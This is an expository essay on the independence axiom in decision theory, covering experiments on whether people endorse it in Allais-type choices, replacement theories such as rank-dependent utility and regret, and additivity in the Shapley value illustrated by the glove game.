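They then ran a new experiment on the axiom about unchosen options, with 451 Americans online. People who had selected that axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect is real for this axiom, but much weaker than in the 2022 laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. The new participants were also surprisingly willing to accept rules, with 78% selecting the axiom and 51% selecting its opposite.

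For independence, the laboratory comparison rests on only 29 conflicts with the opposite rule, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The online data are better evidence, but it is less clear what they show, because Bayle and colleagues explain them in two ways. One explanation is that people leave their violations of independence alone because they reject the axiom. The other is that independence is so complicated that people can't see they have violated it, even with the rule and their choices side by side. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because someone who hasn't understood that her choices break the rule hasn't rejected it.

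Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, kept to axioms that people can break in simple choices between two lotteries, without any mixtures, and so did not test independence in full. They tested dominance, transitivity and two others:

- Consistency: treat two lotteries alike if they give the same prizes with the same probabilities.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a prize that has the same probability in both, replacing it in both with some other prize should not change the choice.

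Branch independence is the part of independence that people violate in Allais's gambles, since his two choice problems differ only in the prize that both options share. Consistency is the premise, used in Savage's table of tickets, that it doesn't matter which tickets win.

The 237 participants, at the University of Bonn, first said whether they wanted each axiom to choose for them. They then made their own choices, and afterwards could review and change any of their answers or choices. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up not endorsing the axiom and still breaking it. About a quarter of the 948 cases (237 people times four axioms) fit one of these definitions, and 70% of those were intentional. For branch independence, 91% were intentional.

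In the 2022 experiment, the result for branch independence had been the opposite. People changed their choices in 55% of the conflicts, and nobody responded by simply dropping the axiom, but there were only 22 conflicts, all from a single question.

### Why the designs disagree

Some of the gap existed before anyone chose a lottery. In Ohio 82% of participants selected branch independence, compared with 40% in Bonn. Herweg and colleagues suspect that the opposite rules in the 2022 experiment caused this difference, because a sensible axiom looks better next to an absurd one. They showed only the real axioms and called them "choice assistants" instead of "rules". This makes sense, but without the opposite rules, nobody can tell how many of the Bonn participants would have accepted any rule they were shown.

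The teams also counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider only if they had selected an axiom and then broken it, so their calculation left out anyone who disliked the axiom from the start, broke it, and would have broken it again. Herweg and colleagues included such people. When Herweg's team excluded them, the intentional share for branch independence fell from 91% to 63%, and the shares for the other axioms also fell by about 30 percentage points.

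Their definitions, however, bias the results in the opposite direction. A participant counted as having made a mistake only after going back and changing a choice. A participant who had rejected the axiom at the start could count as breaking it intentionally just by clicking through the last stage without changing anything. If tired people do nothing, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, fatigue may account for some of the 70%. In nine cases out of ten, people had the same opinion of the axiom at the end as at the start.

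Both teams chose lotteries that were likely to produce violations, but Herweg and colleagues looked for ones that might give a person a reason to break the axiom. In one of their pairs, the dominant lottery pays nothing in a case where the other pays €30, and you might want to avoid that regret. Their 70% is therefore not an estimate for violations in general. Because their display made the regret visible, they also tested 112 more people with the plain display from the 2022 experiment, and 87% of the clear violations of branch independence were still intentional.

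How abstract the axiom is may matter more. Slovic and Tversky's participants read an argument about the gambles in front of them, whereas the Ohio students saw a rule about coloured circles. It is easy to agree to such a rule without considering that one of the circles might stand for a guaranteed fortune, so agreeing to it may not mean accepting it in that case.

Benjamin and colleagues dealt with the complexity by breaking independence into six simpler parts, including the reduction assumption about two-stage gambles. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, presenting the same decision in different forms. When a student chose differently in two forms that were equivalent under one of the six parts, they showed her both choices together. They asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both or to choose differently, and let her change either choice.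 Among the 237 students who returned for a second session some weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible.

This is the best result for independence in any of these experiments, and it suggests that people correct more inconsistencies when they can see them. But students may also have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted (a demand effect), since asking whether it makes sense to choose differently strongly hints that it doesn't. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues also showed students pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the inconsistent pairs. This rules out the possibility that students were changing answers at random, but the hint could still explain the changes, because matching choices gave students no inconsistency to be embarrassed about.

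People also move towards expected utility when nobody mentions an axiom. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman in which people could change some of their earlier choices. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement with expected utility, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Some of what looks like deference to an axiom may therefore just be the result of people reconsidering their choices.

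Despite all of this, inconsistencies with one of the six parts did not decline at all. That part was the condition that outcomes which might have happened, but no longer can, should make no difference. Allais and Samuelson disagreed about something close to this condition in the argument over the coin.

### Whether the pattern is noise

All of this assumes there is a stable pattern to explain. In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and four co-authors, including Kirby Nielsen of the 2022 experiment, questioned this assumption for the common ratio effect, which is closely related to Allais's gambles.

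Suppose you choose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45, and then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The second pair is the first mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, which divides each chance of winning by four. By independence, you should choose the $30 prize both times or the $45 prize both times. In experiments of this kind, many people choose the certain $30 in the first pair and the chance of $45 in the second.

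Someone whose underlying preferences satisfy independence may still waver when she chooses. She might, for example, pick the better option with a probability of one half plus the options' difference in expected utility. If the certain $30 is better by 0.4, she takes it 90% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference by four, to 0.1, so she takes the 25% chance of $30 only 60% of the time. An experimenter who treats any fall in the share of safe choices as a violation of independence will wrongly conclude that she violates it, when she is only less sure because less is at stake.

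To get round this, McGranaghan and co-authors asked people what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $45, and what sum would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $45. Independence implies that the two sums are equal, and they found no systematic difference between them.

*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) replies that valuations have a worse problem. When a risk-averse person converts utility into money, noise in the utility becomes lopsided. The paper proves that under common assumptions about noise, the two average valuations of someone who otherwise obeys expected utility could be any two positive amounts. It prefers a test based on majorities, which counts an effect only if at least half the choices are safe in the first pair and fewer than half are safe in the second. This test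 would not count the wavering person above as showing the effect, since 90% and 60% are both majorities.

Of 143 earlier experiments, 79% show a common ratio effect under the looser criterion. Under the majority criterion, 41% show the effect and 7% show a reverse effect. But in McGranaghan and co-authors' own choice data, both figures are 10% under the majority criterion.

Much of that gap seems to come from which gambles the experimenters chose. Echenique and Tserenjigmid took one set of preferences that violates independence and tested it on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383, about one in ten, produced the common ratio effect. In all of those, the certain prize was within 20% of what the gamble paid on average. Earlier experimenters had concentrated on gambles of roughly this kind, while McGranaghan and co-authors had used a wider range.

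Even a reversed majority doesn't strictly prove a violation of independence. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both pairs and the rest prefer the riskier one in both. If the cautious two thirds always take the certain prize in the first pair but choose at random in the second, the safe share drops from two thirds to one third, even though everyone's preferences satisfy independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that allows for this much noise would treat nearly any result as consistent with independence. They simulated 10,000 experiments on people who did violate independence. The test that allowed for the noise detected the violation in 3 experiments, and the majority test detected it in 9,727.

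The Allais pattern seems to be more than noise, but it holds for certain gambles, mainly ones whose options are close in value, and not for choice under risk in general. This might encourage someone who wants to limit the domain of the independence axiom instead of giving it up.

### From endorsement to rationality

Experimenters in this field usually study what people do and leave it to theorists to say what is rational. Mongin proposes using experiments to help answer both questions. He starts from Allais's "experimental definition of rationality", but whereas Allais picked the rational people himself, most of them decision theorists, Mongin would select them by experiment. Participants choose between lotteries and also judge the rules that bear on their choices. Mongin would exclude as irrational anyone who endorses a rule, sees that her choices break it and carries on regardless. If some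 of the remaining participants endorse a rule, that counts in its favour. A more ambitious version would also study these participants' traits, such as whether they are more cautious than average.

A 2017 experiment by Eli, described by Benjamin and colleagues, comes close to testing whether people keep the axiom or the choice. Participants learned three rules: independence, a rule based on Allais's reasoning, and a rule that recommends the reverse of Allais's pattern. Among those who understood all three, the largest group made Allais's choices.

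However, the procedure gives contradictory results when applied to the newer experiments. It would remove the Ohio participants who kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it. Among the remaining people who had broken branch independence, a large majority in Ohio kept the axiom, while in Bonn those who kept their choices outnumbered those who kept the axiom by nine to one. If reflective people are to be the judges, somebody other than the participants first has to decide which way of making them reflect is fair.

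Mongin expects a more basic objection, that facts about what people endorse can't establish what they ought to do. He answers mainly by pointing to the experiments of the 1970s as proof that the approach can work. But the 2022 experiment contains a good example of what the objectors have in mind. A quarter of the online participants endorsed the opposite of independence, and nobody can obey that rule in every case. Suppose you prefer p to q, and apply the rule with a third lottery r:

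1. Mix each with r in equal parts. By the rule, you now prefer the mixture containing q.
2. Mix both results with r in equal parts again. By the rule, your preference flips back, so you prefer a quarter of p with three quarters of r to a quarter of q with three quarters of r.
3. Go straight from p and q to the same two lotteries in one step. By the rule, you prefer the one containing q.

The second and third steps contradict each other. Yet a participant who changed her choices to fit this rule, as people did in 31% of the online conflicts, would have counted as consistent on that question and stayed among the judges. Logic alone is enough to reject her judgment, but not to decide between Savage and Allais, because a person can either follow independence everywhere or take both of Allais's favoured gambles without contradicting herself.

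## What replaced independence

Someone who takes both of Allais's favoured gambles has to give up independence. The remaining axioms, ordering and continuity, put almost no limits on attitudes to risk. They even allow her to prefer a 10% chance of a prize to a 20% chance of it. Theorists who sided with Allais, or who only wanted to describe people who choose as he did, therefore looked for weaker axioms that would allow his pattern of choices and still rule out most others.

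### Betweenness

One candidate was betweenness. If you prefer lottery p to lottery q, betweenness requires you to rank every mixture of the two below p and above q. If you rank p and q equally, it requires you to rank every mixture of them equally with both. Betweenness follows from independence when the third lottery r is p or q. Someone who accepts only betweenness gives up what independence requires for any other r.

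Betweenness still rules out preferring a mixture to both of its parts. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, because the coin toss is fair, and this preference violates betweenness.

Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, proved a characterisation theorem with betweenness in place of independence. With Allais's three prizes, set u(0) = 0 and u(500) = 1 as before. The value of a lottery is then the number v that solves

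v = (chance of 500) + (chance of 100) × u(100, v).

Unlike in expected utility theory, the utility of 100 million can now depend on v, which measures how good the whole lottery is. Suppose u(100, v) = 0.75 + 0.2v. Gamble 1 gives v = 0.75 + 0.2v, so its value is 0.9375. Solving the equation for Gamble 2 gives about 0.934. Gamble 3 is worth about 0.084 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.10. This person makes Allais's choices because 100 million has a higher utility in a good lottery than in a poor one.

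Dekel considers betweenness appealing as a norm, but some of his reasons are about what theorists need. Proofs that a game has a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, require players who don't mind randomising between equally good strategies. An axiom that makes those proofs work is useful to game theorists, but that doesn't make it a requirement of rationality. Betweenness also turned out not to describe people well. Camerer and Ho, in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, report widespread violations in experiments, though the violations are less systematic when people see the mixture as a gamble in two stages.

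### Gambles that rank the tickets alike

The other main replacement, comonotonic independence, applies the sure-thing principle only to comonotonic gambles. Two gambles are comonotonic if no ticket pays more than another in one gamble and less in the other. When two gambles share a result, changing that result in both must not change the choice between them, provided that all four gambles, the two before the change and the two after, are comonotonic with one another.

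In Savage's table of a hundred tickets, ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12 to 100 in Gamble 2 but more than them in Gamble 3. Because the order of the tickets by payoff differs between these gambles, the restricted axiom doesn't apply to Allais's pair of choices. It does apply if tickets 12 to 100 pay $2,500,000 in both gambles being compared and that payoff is raised to $5,000,000. Those tickets were already the best to draw and ticket 1 was already the worst, so the increase must not change which gamble is preferred.

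A defender of this restriction can give a reason for it, unlike someone who arbitrarily limits an axiom to prizes that are prime numbers of dollars. A shared payment may matter to Allais's prudent man because it can turn the worst ticket into one of many bad tickets. This can't happen if the tickets keep the same order from worst to best.

The restricted axiom leads to rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982 for gambles with known probabilities. It requires a utility function u and a weighting function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. List the prizes from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst prize, and for each step up the list add the gain in utility multiplied by w(the chance of getting at least that far). With u(0) = 0, u(100) = a and u(500) = 1, the four gambles are worth:

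- Gamble 1: a
- Gamble 2: w(0.99) × a + w(0.10) × (1 − a)
- Gamble 3: w(0.11) × a
- Gamble 4: w(0.10)

Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

a > w(0.10) / (1 − w(0.99) + w(0.10)),

and preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

a < w(0.10) / w(0.11).

Some value of a satisfies both conditions exactly when the denominator on the first line is larger than the denominator on the second, which means that

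1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

The last percentage point before certainty must therefore carry more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. Suppose that w(0.10) = 0.15, w(0.11) = 0.16 and w(0.99) = 0.95. The last point then has a weight of 0.05 and the step from 10% to 11% has a weight of 0.01, and any a between 0.75 and 0.9375 produces Allais's pattern. If w(p) = p, both weights are 0.01, and a would have to be both more and less than 10/11 to produce the pattern, which is the contradiction from expected utility theory.

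The weights allow Allais's pattern without requiring it. With the same w, someone for whom a = 0.95 takes Gambles 1 and 3, as Savage did.

Rank-dependent utility also conflicts with betweenness. If w(p) = p², which allows Allais's pattern for any a between about 0.33 and 0.83, a 50% chance of 500 million is worth 0.25, the same as a certain sum with utility 0.25. Tossing a coin to decide between the gamble and the sum gives a 25% chance of 500 million, a 50% chance of the sum and a 25% chance of nothing. This mixture is worth 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75, or about 0.19, so it is worse than either of the two equally good options. Theorists could conclude from Allais's gambles that independence was too strong for people who choose as he did, but they couldn't tell from the gambles which part of it to keep.

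### Prospect theory and the worse gamble

The best-known theory with weighted probabilities also had to be revised. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky gave each prize a weight that depended only on its own probability. This accommodated Allais's choices, but it could also favour a plainly worse gamble.

Suppose that the value of a prize is its amount in dollars, that a 10% chance has a weight of 0.15, and that a 5% chance has a weight of 0.10. A 10% chance of $100 is then worth 0.15 × 100 = 15. Changing this to a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99 only lowers a prize, so nobody should want the change. But the new gamble is worth 0.10 × 100 + 0.10 × 99 = 19.9, because two 5% chances have a total weight of 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 for a single 10% chance.

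The 1979 theory avoided such results by assuming that people first discard any option that is obviously worse than another. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) replaced that assumption with rank-dependent weights, applied separately to gains and losses. The weights of a prize's parts add up to the same total however finely the prize is split. With the same numbers, the worse gamble is worth 0.15 × 99 + 0.10 × 1 = 14.95, just below 15.

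Tversky and Kahneman made the change because the old weights were hard to extend to gambles with many prizes and could violate dominance, a principle many theorists are reluctant to give up. But people sometimes choose a dominated gamble when its description hides that it is dominated, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that the 1992 version can no longer explain those choices. They kept the general principle even though their theory was meant to describe behaviour and no longer fit some of the cases.

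### Plans that fall apart

Defenders of independence needed to rely on more than the axiom seeming obvious. They usually argue from what happens when a person who violates it has to make her choice partway through a gamble.

In Mongin's version of the gambles, the lottery L pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Suppose a game ends at once with probability 0.89, and if it continues, the player chooses between L and a certain 100 million. In one version of the game, the early ending pays 100 million, so planning to take the certain prize is equivalent to Gamble 1 and planning to take L is equivalent to Gamble 2. In the other version, the early ending pays nothing, and the same plans are equivalent to Gambles 3 and 4. Someone with Allais's preferences plans to take the certain prize in the first version and L in the second. But if the game continues, she faces the same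 two options in both versions. If she considers only what is still possible, she makes the same choice both times and abandons one of her plans.

Suppose she has the weights from before, with w(10/11) = 0.80 and a = 0.85. In the version that may end with nothing, planning to take L is worth 0.15 and planning to take the certain prize is worth 0.16 × 0.85 = 0.136, so she plans to take L. If she reaches the choice, L is worth 0.80 and the certain prize is worth 0.85, so she takes the prize instead.

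This can also make her willing to give up part of the top prize to avoid information. If she has to choose before learning whether the game has ended early, she chooses L and keeps a gamble worth 0.15. If she learns first, she will switch and end up with a gamble worth 0.136. Even if the top prize's utility fell from 1 to 0.95, she would still prefer to choose in ignorance, which would be worth 0.1425.

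The argument from broken plans to independence needs four premises:

1. She judges a plan by the overall chances of each prize that it gives her.
2. Once a risk is past, it makes no difference to how she ranks her remaining options.
3. When she has to choose, she takes whatever she prefers at that moment.
4. A rational person doesn't make plans that she will abandon without learning anything unexpected.

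The same reasoning works for any lotteries p, q and r, so these premises support independence in general, not just in Allais's case. Peter Hammond gave the best-known proof of this kind in 1988. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) summarises it as showing that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is either inconsistent over time or not a consequentialist. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises Hammond's argument but offers a related one, based on sequences of bets that guarantee a loss.

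### Which premise to reject

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the third premise. The forum post *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* describes his resolute agent as someone who updates her beliefs but carries out the plan she chose in advance. She takes L as planned and gets Gamble 4. A naive agent plans to take L but switches to the certain prize. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch and plans for it, which is why she would pay to remain ignorant. The resolute agent avoids that payment, but she has to take L when she judges the certain 100 million to be better. It isn't obvious why she should keep to the plan at that point if she could drop it without penalty.

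Machina objected to the second premise. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) records the charge that people who violate independence will end up "making book against themselves", and Machina's reply that such arguments rely on a further, unstated assumption. The assumption is that a person should choose as if the risks she has already run had never existed. In his example, a mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. The child who loses asks for another toss, pointing out that she preferred tossing to deciding. She can answer that the child has already had a fair chance. She isn't forcing herself to stick to a plan, because she now prefers handing over the treat to tossing again.

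The mother's answer is convincing, but it depends on fairness between two children. Allais's case involves only one person, and she must still care about an 89% chance of nothing after escaping it. However, the second premise is close to what Allais denied in the argument over the coin, and to the part of independence that the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study kept violating as often as before. Anyone who rejected independence because they think risks should be judged together will probably reject this premise too.

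The philosopher Lara Buchak gives a reason why the whole gamble should matter. Her risk-weighted expected utility uses the rank-dependent formula, where the risk function w measures how much a person cares about benefits she gets only if things go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two people who would rather have one cup of coffee than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory gives both of them a utility function that flattens out, as if both got less from the second cup. In Buchak's theory, the coffee lover can value one cup at 1 and two cups at exactly 2. With w(p) = p², the coin toss is worth only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to her, so she takes the single cup.

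Buchak's theory explains why someone might have Allais's preferences, but it doesn't stop that person from abandoning her plans. According to *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, Brian Weatherson argues that a single principle forces Buchak's risk function back to w(p) = p. Under this principle, if a problem contains only one real choice, any option that is rational to plan must also be rational to choose when the time comes. The game with L is such a problem. The post replies that the plan concerns a whole gamble, some of whose value may lie in branches the player never reaches, while the later choice concerns only a fragment of that gamble. Weatherson concedes that violating the principle brings no sure loss, only an alleged inconsistency. This makes his objection weaker than the objection about paying for ignorance, which leaves the agent worse off by her own standards.

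### Giving up ordering instead

In *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, Seidenfeld (1988) responded to these problems differently, keeping independence and giving up the requirement that a person can rank any two options. According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, he tried to show that dropping independence leads to incoherence in sequences of choices, and that one way of dropping ordering, proposed by Isaac Levi, does not.

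Levi's rule uses a set of evaluations instead of one, and an option is permissible if at least one of them ranks it first. Suppose a person hasn't settled how good 100 million is compared with 500 million, and her set contains every value of a from 0.85 to 0.95. By expected utility, Gamble 1 is best when a is above 10/11 and Gamble 4 when a is below it. Both are therefore permissible, although no single value of a makes each strictly better than its alternative.

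She also never has to abandon a plan, though she may change her mind. Each value of a in the set obeys independence, so if planning to take L is best under some value, taking L is still best under that value when the time comes.

The drawback of this protection is that Levi's criterion permits Gambles 2 and 3 as readily as Gambles 1 and 4, so it can't explain why so many people choose in Allais's direction. Daniel Ellsberg's bets on an urn with unknown proportions of coloured balls challenge Savage's theory in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that, without a further rule, Levi's criterion allows the popular choices in these bets but doesn't obviously explain them. The criterion also doesn't fit Allais's prudent man, who wasn't undecided about Gamble 1.

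### Counting regret as part of the outcome

Another option, which was open to Savage, is to keep both ordering and independence and redescribe the prizes. If the result of losing with Gamble 2 is described as "nothing with regret" and the result of losing with Gamble 4 as just "nothing", the sure-thing principle no longer connects the two choices.

Howard Raiffa, an early decision theorist, complained that with this flexibility, two payoffs of zero may no longer count as the same outcome. Philosophers have tried to limit it with rules about when outcomes differ. Broome proposed that two outcomes differ only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier objected that a reason someone could have for a preference may not be the reason this person has. If she violated an axiom through carelessness, a theorist could still excuse her by citing a regret that would have been reasonable.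 Another rule is to distinguish outcomes only when the person actually prefers one of them. But Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that it is far from clear that she would understand the theorist's new table, let alone agree with it.

Baccelli and Mongin's more basic complaint is that the redescription is incomplete. If losing with Gamble 2 brings regret, so should holding Gamble 1 when one of the ten tickets for the top prize comes up. They therefore ask what happens when regret is included in every outcome where it would occur.

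One rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret on any ticket is smallest. With a = 0.85, the largest regret from choosing Gamble 1 is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, on a ticket that would have won 500 million, and the largest from choosing Gamble 2 is 0.85, on ticket 1. So you choose Gamble 1. The largest regrets for Gambles 3 and 4 are also 0.15 and 0.85, so you choose Gamble 3 as well. Regret compares what two options pay on the same ticket, and the two choices are identical on tickets 1 to 11, so there is no longer a difference between "nothing with regret" and "nothing".

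Disappointment, by contrast, compares what you got with what the same gamble led you to expect. Gamble 2 pays 139 million on average and Gamble 4 pays 50 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing after Gamble 2. Baccelli and Mongin say that a very prudent person, who judges each gamble by its worst result, would then make Allais's choices. But on their figures, such a person would choose Gamble 3 over Gamble 4, because Gamble 3 pays only 11 million on average and getting nothing from it is less disappointing. Averaging over the results can produce Allais's choices. Let a = 0.7, and let a shortfall of z million reduce utility by 0.005 × √z. Gamble 1 is then worth 0.700 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.695, while Gamble 4 is worth 0.068 and Gamble 3 is worth 0.062.

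However, this person violates the sure-thing principle, because her feelings about ticket 1 depend on what the other tickets pay. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a properly developed theory of such feelings can keep the principle or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. One theory of regret they mention reproduces the choices by assuming that each option has its own draw, but it also gives up the principle.

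In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) use separate draws and try to keep the axioms. They focus mainly on decisions such as a doctor's, where causing a death with a new drug may seem worse than failing to prevent one. In their theory, an outcome records which option you chose, what it gave you and what every other option would have given you. They apply the usual axioms, including independence, to lotteries over these enriched outcomes, and the usual theorem gives a utility function.

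Koch and colleagues take their example of the common ratio effect from Kahneman and Tversky. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Koch and colleagues set utility equal to the money you receive plus 1 − e^(−λr), where r is how much more you received than the other option would have paid. With λ = 0.003, this utility matches most people's preference in both choices.

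The formula requires an extraordinary amount of regret. Getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 lowers utility as much as losing about $163,000. A smaller λ makes regret milder, but at 0.002 the formula already ranks the 80% chance above the certain $3,000. The formula also relies on the separate draws. It can't produce Allais's pattern on Savage's hundred tickets, where one draw settles both gambles, for the same reason that the regret rule can't.

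Independence also plays no role in this solution. When outcomes are described only in terms of money, the second pair of options mixes each option in the first pair with the same 75% chance of nothing. In the enriched description, getting nothing after choosing one option is a different outcome from getting nothing after choosing the other, so the two options no longer share a third lottery and the axiom doesn't apply. Baccelli and Mongin call this logical triviality. They wanted a redescription under which the axiom would *require* the second choice given the first, but here it only permits it.

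Koch and colleagues also show how much else the enriched axioms permit. Suppose that lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, and that you always pick whichever of two lotteries is more likely to pay the higher number. You then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because the first lottery in each pair has a 5/9 chance of paying more. These choices form a cycle over the lotteries themselves but not over enriched outcomes, because having A when the alternative was B is a different outcome from having A when the alternative was C.

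The enriched axioms rule out some preferences, but many of these are between things that nobody could be offered as alternatives, such as choosing A when B was the other option and choosing C when A was the other option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists preferences over impossible objects among the standard worries about redescription. To get back to ordinary choices, Koch and colleagues add an axiom that makes unrealised outcomes irrelevant. Under the strongest form of this axiom, utility depends only on the prize you receive, and Allais's choices contradict the axioms again.

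## Additivity in sharing the gains of cooperation

Most theorists who gave up independence adopted a different way of ranking gambles. Game theorists objected to additivity in a similar way, but several of them replaced the axiom and still derived Shapley's rule for dividing the gains.

### Shapley's four axioms

A cooperative game consists of a set of players, N, and a characteristic function v, which states what each group of players can earn on its own. A group with no members earns nothing. If everyone works together they earn v(N), and the problem is how to divide it. In 1953 Shapley laid down axioms for a rule that gives every player a share in every game. In their usual modern form there are four:

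- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players get equal shares if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity across games: if each group earns in a third game the sum of what it earns in v and in w, then each player's share in the third game is the sum of her shares in v and w.

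Efficiency and additivity are easy to confuse because both involve sums. Efficiency is about the sum of different players' shares in one game, while additivity is about the sum of one player's shares in different games. A rule that gives every player nothing satisfies additivity but not efficiency.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

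where n is the number of players and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. So if the players arrive in a random order and each is paid what she adds on arrival, the Shapley value is her average pay.

The proof starts with unanimity games, in which a group earns a fixed amount c if it includes every member of some set S, and otherwise earns nothing. Players outside S are null, so they get nothing. Players in S are symmetric, so by efficiency they get c/|S| each. The first three axioms therefore determine every player's share in these games, but they do so in few others.

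Additivity extends the result to all other games, because every characteristic function is a sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) explain how to find this sum in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*. Starting with the smallest groups, they subtract from each group's earnings the amounts already assigned to the smaller groups inside it. The remainder is the group's Harsanyi dividend, which can be negative.

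### The glove game

Player r owns a right glove, and players l₁ and l₂ each own a left glove. A pair sells for 12 and a single glove is worthless. So r earns 12 with either of the others, all three together also earn 12, and every other group earns nothing. The game breaks up like this:

| Unanimity game | r | l₁ | l₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r and l₁ needed, worth 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| r and l₂ needed, worth 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
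| All three needed, worth −12 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Glove game (the sum) | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The third game is needed because the first two together credit all three players with 24, as if r had two right gloves. The orders of arrival give the same answer. In two-thirds of them, r arrives second or third, completes a pair and is paid 12.

Many people find this division odd. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon point out in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations* that r gets four times as much as either of the others even though a right glove alone is worth nothing. An economist might instead complain that r gets too little, because r and l₁ receive 10 between them under the Shapley value but could leave, sell their pair and share 12.

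The core is the set of divisions of v(N) that no group can improve on by leaving. In the glove game, r and l₁ must together get at least 12, which leaves nothing for l₂. The same argument applied to r and l₂ leaves nothing for l₁. The core therefore contains only the division in which r gets all 12.

This is a reasonable prediction if the left-glove owners compete, since each can undercut the other until the price of a left glove is almost zero. But they could also agree to sell only together. Then r would need them as much as they need her, and they might well hold out for half of the 12, or 3 each. The core also changes abruptly with the number of competitors. With one left-glove owner, it allows any split of the 12, but with two or a hundred, it gives r everything. The Shapley value gives r 6 with one left-glove owner, 8 with two, and about 11.88 with a hundred.

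Most people seem to think a fair division gives the key player less than the Shapley value does, whereas the core gives that player more. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked people with no stake in the result to divide money among three others. One of their games was the glove game with $40 to share, presented only as a list of what each group was worth. The key player would get $40 in the core, $26.67 under the Shapley value and $13.33 in an equal split. On average, people gave the key player $17.70 when the recipients had earned the groups' worths by answering quiz questions, and $18.33 when the worths were assigned at random. In a hypothetical version about musicians dividing $400, the average was about $217.

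### Playing two games at once

Anyone who keeps the other three axioms but wants r to get all 12 has to reject additivity. The conflict appears when the glove players can also earn a bonus of 12, but only if all three take part. Then r and either left-glove owner can earn 12 together, and all three can earn 24. They would earn the same amounts if r had two separate partnerships, one with l₁ and one with l₂, each worth 12.

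The same game can be described as two partnerships, each between r and one other player and worth 12, or as a glove game worth 12 plus a bonus of 12 shared by all three players. Additivity requires both descriptions to lead to the same shares. If each partnership is split equally, r gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If r gets the whole of the glove game and the bonus is split equally, r gets 16 and the others get 4 each. The Shapley value avoids this conflict by giving r only 8 in the glove game, which adds up to 12 with r's 4 from the bonus.

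In 1957 the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that players cannot be expected to play a combined game as if it were two separate ones, because it has its own structure, which may lead to quite different outcomes. For example, in the glove game r can play the left-glove owners off against each other because she needs only one of them, but she needs both to get the bonus. The core, which gives r everything in the glove game, allows her any amount from 0 to 24 in the combined game.

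Luce and Raiffa also examined additivity as a principle for an arbitrator, and one of their examples was this same combined game, with different units. Since l₁ and l₂ can together prevent r from gaining anything, the arbitrator could treat them as one side and r as the other and give each side 12, which agrees with the Shapley value. He could instead divide the 24 equally among the three people, which disagrees with it.

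They offered a second example to anyone who preferred dividing by sides. Suppose r and l₁ earn 12, all three earn 24, and no other group earns anything. Under division by sides, r and l₁ split their 12 equally, then together take half of the additional 12 and leave the other half to l₂. This gives 9 each to r and l₁ and 6 to l₂. Dividing the additional 12 by heads gives 10, 10 and 4, which is the Shapley value. So each way of arbitrating agrees with additivity in one example and violates it in the other.

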